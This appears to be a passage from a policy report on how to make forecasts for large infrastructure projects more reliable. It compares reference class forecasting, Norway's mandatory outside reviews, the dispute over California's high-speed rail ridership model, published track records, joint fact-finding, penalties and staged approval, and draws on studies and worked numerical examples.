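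In November 2026 Democrats won a majority on the commission, starting in January. Swartz (2026), in *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*, reports that Southern's five-year spending plan could grow from $85 billion to $100 billion if its utilities build the next round of power plants themselves. Peter Hubbard, one of the Democrats, promised to scrutinize Georgia Power's future requests closely. But a commissioner acknowledged that reversing past decisions would be difficult, according to WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026). The new majority will therefore probably have more influence over the next forecast than over plants the commission has already approved.

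## Which checks have made forecasts more reliable

Georgia's commissioners had little to judge the utility's forecast by except the utility's own data and their staff's adjustments to it. Other governments have tried to correct forecasts before anyone votes on them, or to penalize those who supply bad ones. The best evidence comes from Britain and Norway and concerns construction costs. Much less is known about what improves demand forecasts.

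### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar finished projects. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who conceived the idea, liked to illustrate it with a school curriculum he had helped to write. His team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked its most experienced member how similar teams had done, and he recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He saw no reason to think this team was better, and the curriculum took another eight years to finish.

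For a construction project, a planner first picks a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. The planner then works out how far their costs exceeded their estimates, and raises the new estimate by enough to have covered the overruns on a chosen share of those projects. In *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009), Flyvbjerg gives the uplifts for British railways as 40% for a 50% chance of staying within budget (P50) and 68% for a 90% chance (P90). A railway first estimated at £4 billion would therefore have a P50 budget of £5.6 billion and a P90 budget of about £6.7 billion.

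Planners first used the method in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Their estimate of £320 million included about £65 million of contingency. Replacing that contingency with the rail uplifts gave a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of avoiding an overrun, or £400 million for an 80% chance. The city later combined parts of two planned lines into one, which opened in 2014 at a cost of about £776 million, against an approved limit of £545 million. The improved early estimate covered only one of the planned lines and could not prevent the later disputes with contractors.

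The British Treasury made adjustments of this kind compulsory in 2003. Its guidance covers costs, durations and benefits, but the Department for Transport applies the method only to costs and does not correct passenger forecasts this way. The Treasury uses "optimism bias" for the whole gap between estimates and results, whatever caused it. Psychologists use the term more narrowly, but the Treasury's broader definition lets an official add 40% to an estimate without accusing anyone of lying.

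*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) tested whether the rule had worked. A 2002 study for the Treasury had found an average overrun of 38% on 50 large public projects. Park examined 39 British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, and found an average overrun of 5%.

This shows that budgets became more realistic, but not that forecasters got better at telling a cheap project from an expensive one. An uplift of 31% would reduce an average overrun from 38% to 5% even if engineers estimated and built as before. The two groups also differ in that the earlier one covered public procurement in general, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads.

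Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had used computer simulations of risk and no reference class.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which projects were budgeted | P50 | P70 |
| Share that should have stayed within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Share that did | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Standard deviation of overruns | 39.7% | 27.2% |

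The American budgets were supposed to be more cautious, but projects exceeded them more often. This is good evidence that simulations based on a planner's own list of risks leave something out. British costs varied more relative to budget, from 58% under to 176% over, but the worst project accounts for about half of that variance. Without it, the two countries' spreads are similar. British planners were right more often on average, but they were no better at predicting which project would go wrong.

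Park left out cancelled and unfinished projects, as well as any cost growth before the design was complete. HS2 is therefore missing, although officials had used this kind of comparison to reassure ministers about its budget.

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method can correct for lying. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where political motives were the main cause of error, since a promoter who wants a low figure will not voluntarily adopt a higher one. Kahneman told Park that it should correct for lies too, as long as an independent agency does the checking, because past overruns include the effects of past lies. Park thinks the British results support Kahneman. They are consistent with Kahneman's view, but nobody knows how much of the original 38% was deliberate.

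Kahneman's argument also assumes that promoters don't adapt. A promoter who wants a £1 billion budget and expects a 40% uplift can submit an estimate of £714 million. If enough promoters do this, the uplift has to rise, and those who estimate honestly end up with inflated budgets. A promoter can also argue that its project belongs in a reference class with smaller overruns, or that its managers are unusually good. And a large contingency is easy to spend once everybody knows it is there.

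Even an uplift set honestly may not change which projects get built. Eliasson and Fosgerau pointed out that if a government applies one uplift to every project and builds the same number as before, it will choose the same projects. Suppose two railways and a road would each cost $1 billion, with benefits of $1.5 billion, $1.4 billion and $1.3 billion. A 40% uplift on all three costs lowers every benefit-cost ratio but leaves the order unchanged. If the railways need a 40% uplift but the road needs only 15%, the ratios become 1.07, 1.00 and 1.13, and the road moves from last to first. Uplifts can therefore improve choices between types of project whose usual errors are known. They would not reveal that the first railway's tunnel runs through bad rock and will cost twice as much as the second's.

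These checks are still useful because a finance ministry that knows its railways will cost 40% more than estimated can plan its borrowing properly, whichever railways it picks.

### Compulsory outside review in Norway

An outside reviewer can examine an individual project. Norway has required such reviews for large state projects since 2000, after a run of scandals over public investments in the 1980s and 1990s. The threshold was originally 500 million kroner and is now 1 billion for most projects, according to *Dagens ordning*, a description of the scheme by Concept, a research programme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

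Before Norway's Parliament votes, consultants check the agency's management plan and cost estimate, make their own analysis of the uncertainty, and recommend a budget. They must not have worked on the project before. Since 2005, an earlier review has also examined whether the agency has chosen the right kind of project. The Norwegian government's current rules (Regjeringen, 2025) keep both reviews and normally set Parliament's budget at the P85 estimate, less the value of a list of items that managers could cut if money ran short.

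The agency building the project normally works to the P50 estimate and needs its ministry's consent to spend any more of the P85 sum. This addresses the worry about contingencies well, because Parliament knows what it may have to pay and the project's managers still have a reason to economise.

Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, compared 18 large road projects estimated before external quality assurance was introduced with 22 estimated under it. On average, the earlier projects finished 13% over budget and the later ones 11% under. The share that went over budget fell from 72% to 27%. Odeck and colleagues concluded that quality assurance had reduced overruns but had not made the road authority's estimates more accurate, because the authority now overestimated costs by almost as much as it had once underestimated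 them.

I think that verdict is too harsh on the authority.

If the estimates are sound, only 15% of projects should exceed a P85 budget, and the average project should finish well below it. Given how much the later projects varied, correct P85 budgets would have left the average one about 18% under budget. The average project actually finished 11% under, and 27% of projects went over, which suggests that the budgets were still slightly too low for P85, though 22 projects are too few to be sure.

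Welde and Klakegg (2022) found much the same with more data in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*. About 25% of 96 Norwegian government projects went over budget, which is a good record by international standards but more than the 15% that P85 implies.

*Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, a comparison of Norway and Sweden, points out that some of the improvement comes from larger budgets. Other reforms may have helped too. Eliasson cites evidence that more competitive procurement reduced overruns on Norwegian roads in the same period. But overruns on the smallest road projects, which the scheme does not cover, stayed at about 11%. Larger projects below the threshold did seem to improve, perhaps because the same estimators worked on them.

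The reviewers appear to add to the projects' own assessments. *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, reports that they consistently judge uncertainty to be greater than project staff do.

The scheme's main weakness is that the decisive cost review comes late. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol (2015) found that the cost of Norwegian road projects typically rose by 30–50% during early planning and hardly at all during construction. Concept (2025) describes the same pattern in its evaluations of 45 finished projects. By the time the consultants confirm that a road will cost 40% more than politicians were first told, lock-in may have made the project hard to reject.

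Politicians can also strike a deal before the review. The city, the region and the state negotiated a package of transport investments for the Oslo area, worth about 100 billion kroner between 2017 and 2036. Each project in it must still pass the review, but rejecting one could jeopardize the whole deal. State-owned companies that are responsible for their own investments are exempt from the review. And although the agency, unlike Nalcor's government at Muskrat Falls, cannot pick its reviewer, the ministry sponsoring a project orders the review jointly with the finance ministry and pays for it.

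### Reviewing California's ridership model

Outside reviewers can also disagree with each other. In 2008 California's voters approved bonds for a high-speed railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The state's High-Speed Rail Authority relied on ridership forecasts from a model by the consultancy Cambridge Systematics, and a state senate committee asked the University of California to examine the model. David Brownstone, Mark Hansen and Samer Madanat reported in 2010 that it was too unreliable for policy decisions. They judged its margin of error wide enough to include both healthy profits and serious losses.

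The survey behind the model included far more air and rail passengers than their share of real journeys, and the reviewers thought the firm had corrected for this in a way that did not suit its type of model. The firm had also replaced some values estimated from the survey with values it found more plausible, including the one for how much travellers mind a long gap between trains. Raising that value makes a railway with frequent trains look more attractive.

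Cambridge Systematics replied that such adjustments were normal professional practice, and the Authority presented the dispute as one between academics and practitioners. Modellers do sometimes need to overrule implausible results, but Charles Lave's imaginary planner, who cut an income assumption because the passenger forecast looked too low, would have given the same defence. A reviewer can distinguish a justified correction from one made to reach a preferred forecast only if the modeller records each change and shows the forecast without it.

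The Authority then set up its own panel of specialists, chaired by Frank Koppelman of Northwestern University. In 2011 the panel found the model's results reasonable for business and environmental planning but asked for improvements, and Cambridge Systematics later rebuilt the model with new survey data. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because a forecast can be reasonable by professional standards and still be too uncertain to show whether a railway will make money. But a promoter can quote "reasonable" in a press release, and the Authority had appointed the panel itself.

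Ridership came up again in June 2025, when the Federal Railroad Administration reviewed about $4 billion in grants to the project. It accused the Authority of overstating ridership and cited missed deadlines and a shortfall of about $7 billion for the first section, in the Central Valley. The Authority rejected the findings, and the federal government cancelled the grants in July. The agency was independent of the promoter, but that did not make it neutral, because it was part of an administration that was openly hostile to the railway.

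No high-speed trains are running yet, so the ridership forecasts remain untested. The estimated cost of the San Francisco–Los Angeles line rose from about $33 billion in 2008 to between $89 billion and $128 billion in the Authority's 2024 business plan. Inflation explains part of that increase, but the long debate over the ridership model did not help anyone foresee the rest.

### Published track records

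Publishing how earlier forecasts turned out is cheaper than reviewing each new one, and reference class forecasting requires such records, but they are scarce. Park had to take the "before" figures from the Treasury's old study because British departments keep project files for only about six years and had discarded them. Neither Norway nor Sweden requires evaluation of finished projects. Swedish project reports may list what planners added along the way, but according to Eliasson they rarely give the cost of each addition, so nobody can say how much of an overrun it caused.

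The United States has the longest public record of ridership forecasts for urban railways. Forecasts have come closer to actual ridership over the federal transit agency's successive studies, although the latest test was easier. Publishing the results probably helped by showing the agency that it had a problem, but the agency also introduced new tools. It began examining local forecasts with its own software in the early 2000s, and in the 2010s it offered cities a ready-made ridership model called STOPS, which is based on how people use existing lines and gives cities far fewer settings to adjust. Nobody has separated the effect of publication from that of the new tools.

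Promoters can still influence a track record by choosing which forecast to compare with the result, as Portland's did by lowering their forecast shortly before the line opened. To prevent this, an agency has to archive the forecast officials used when they chose the project, along with its assumptions, before anyone knows the result.

### Agreeing on the facts together

A more accurate forecast is of little use if half the people involved refuse to believe it, which is the argument for the negotiated knowledge that De Bruijn and Leijten proposed. The parties usually produce it through joint fact-finding, which does not require them to agree on what they want. They write the question together, choose experts whom both sides trust, and agree on data, methods and the meaning of the possible results before anyone does the calculations. Everyone gets the same access to the data, and the experts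 report what they could not resolve.

Settling choices such as the discount rate and traffic data before the calculation matters most, because neither side yet knows exactly which options will help it. Afterwards, each side can work out which choice to attack, as the Stuttgart station's opponents did with the definition of "good" operating quality.

Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) describes a well-known success from the United Nations negotiations on the law of the sea in the 1970s. India, speaking for developing countries, wanted mining companies to pay $60 million in advance for each site on the deep seabed. The United States wanted no advance fee. Neither side could say how a fee would affect a mine's finances until delegates began using a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both sides came to accept the model as impartial. It showed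 that a company paying $60 million five years before earning anything would probably not mine at all, and India's delegate agreed to reconsider. It also showed that mines could afford some fee, which surprised the Americans, who had relied largely on the mining companies for information, and both sides changed their positions.

The model seems to have mattered because either side could put its own proposal into it and see the result. This was not joint fact-finding in the strict sense, since the delegates had not commissioned the model together.

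The case also illustrates the main objection to negotiated knowledge, that people can agree on something false. The negotiators were arranging how to share the profits of an industry they expected to begin soon. Metal prices were then lower than expected, no commercial deep-sea mine opened in the rest of the century, and in 1994 governments dropped the detailed financial terms. The model had been useful for comparing fees, but the delegates' agreement on it was not evidence that mining would take place.

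Opposing sides in a megaproject dispute might settle on a traffic forecast halfway between their own, although both could be too high. Taxpayers who will cover an overrun seldom take part in the negotiations. A promoter with more staff can also shape the shared study by supplying most of its data, or use the process to delay critics until construction is under way. One partial safeguard is to compare the agreed figure with a reference class of similar past projects, whose results are unaffected by the compromise.

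### Penalties and shared costs

Flyvbjerg doubted that better methods would help where people preferred a wrong answer. He wanted forecasters to share the cost of errors caused by misrepresentation, and proposed professional and occasionally criminal penalties for those who "consistently and foreseeably" produce deceptive forecasts. The investors' suit over Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel shows that forecasters can face large claims, but one lawsuit is little evidence of whether forecasts improved afterwards.

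Penalties based on a forecaster's long record are much fairer than penalties for one bad result. Suppose an honest forecaster's errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30%. A rule that fined anyone whose project went more than 20% over would punish this forecaster a quarter of the time, and more often if the government tends to choose projects whose estimates were too low. Forecasters would then have good reason to pad every estimate. Ignoring that selection effect, the same forecaster's average error over twenty unrelated projects would exceed 20% only about once in 700 times. Penalties based on documents, such as a letter that repeats an estimate its author knows to be out of date, are also much fairer than penalties for one bad result.

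It may be simpler to make promoters pay for overruns. Flyvbjerg suggested replacing grants for particular types of project with a fixed sum that a city can spend as it likes, so that every dollar of overrun on a railway leaves a dollar less for the city's other plans. This would remove much of the incentive Don Pickrell found in Buffalo to choose expensive lines.

Flyvbjerg also wanted private investors to put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee, because he expected people who risk their own money to check the forecast. But in the same article he describes the Channel Tunnel, which private investors financed. Its construction went 80% over budget, and its revenues reached only half the forecast. Toll roads with inflated traffic forecasts have also often attracted private money. Private capital still moves some of the loss away from taxpayers, unless the government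 later rescues the investors.

### Approvals that can be reversed

Staged approval is meant to keep early estimates, which are expected to be poor, from deciding whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a tunnel would bring benefits of $1.3 billion and has a 70% chance of costing $1 billion and a 30% chance of costing $2 billion. Its expected cost is also $1.3 billion, so a government that commits itself now can expect to gain nothing. If the government first spends $50 million investigating the ground, its expected gain is $160 million, but only if it is willing to cancel the tunnel when the rock is bad.

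Sweden has the stages but seldom cancels a project. To change that, Eliasson suggests that the government say repeatedly that a place in the national plan is not a promise to build. He also wants planners to stop describing projects as "needed", and to reject weak ones instead of leaving them on a waiting list. Finally, he would publish a list of projects just outside the plan. If a railway's cost then rose by 2 billion kronor, everyone could see which bypass had lost its place, and the people who wanted the bypass would have a reason to scrutinise the railway.

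He does not claim that anyone has tested these proposals as a package. They cost money, because planners must investigate projects that nobody will build. A sponsor can defeat the system by signing contracts or clearing land early, which makes cancellation expensive before the final decision. The suggestion about rival projects looks the most promising, because it gives someone other than the finance ministry an interest in an accurate estimate.

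### Matching the check to the problem

The checks work on different faults. Bias here means a consistent error in one direction, whatever its cause.

| Check | Bias | Concealment | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Corrects the average, but not individual errors | Gets round it, if past results are public | Helps little if people dispute the class |
| Outside review | Reduces it, at least for costs | Can expose it, if reviewers see internal figures | Helps if both sides trust the reviewer |
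| Published track records | Reveal it, years later | Make it riskier | May help a forecaster with a good record |
| Joint fact-finding | Helps only if the parties' biases differ | Works only if data are shared | Its main purpose |
| Penalties and cost sharing | Weaken the motive for it | May deter it or drive it off paper | Help little |
| Reversible approval | Limits the damage | Allows time for facts to emerge | Lets opponents be heard again |

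At Muskrat Falls, a reference class would have been valuable because it did not depend on Nalcor's honesty. Ministers could have compared the costs of other large dams with their estimates, even without seeing the $497 million that Edmund Martin kept from them. On the Columbia River, staff already had a nearly correct estimate, so legislators needed a rule requiring staff to disclose it. Without one, they depended on a critic's records request. In the Lyon-Turin dispute, agreeing beforehand on how to count lost fuel tax and the benefits to shippers would have helped more than another forecast from either side.
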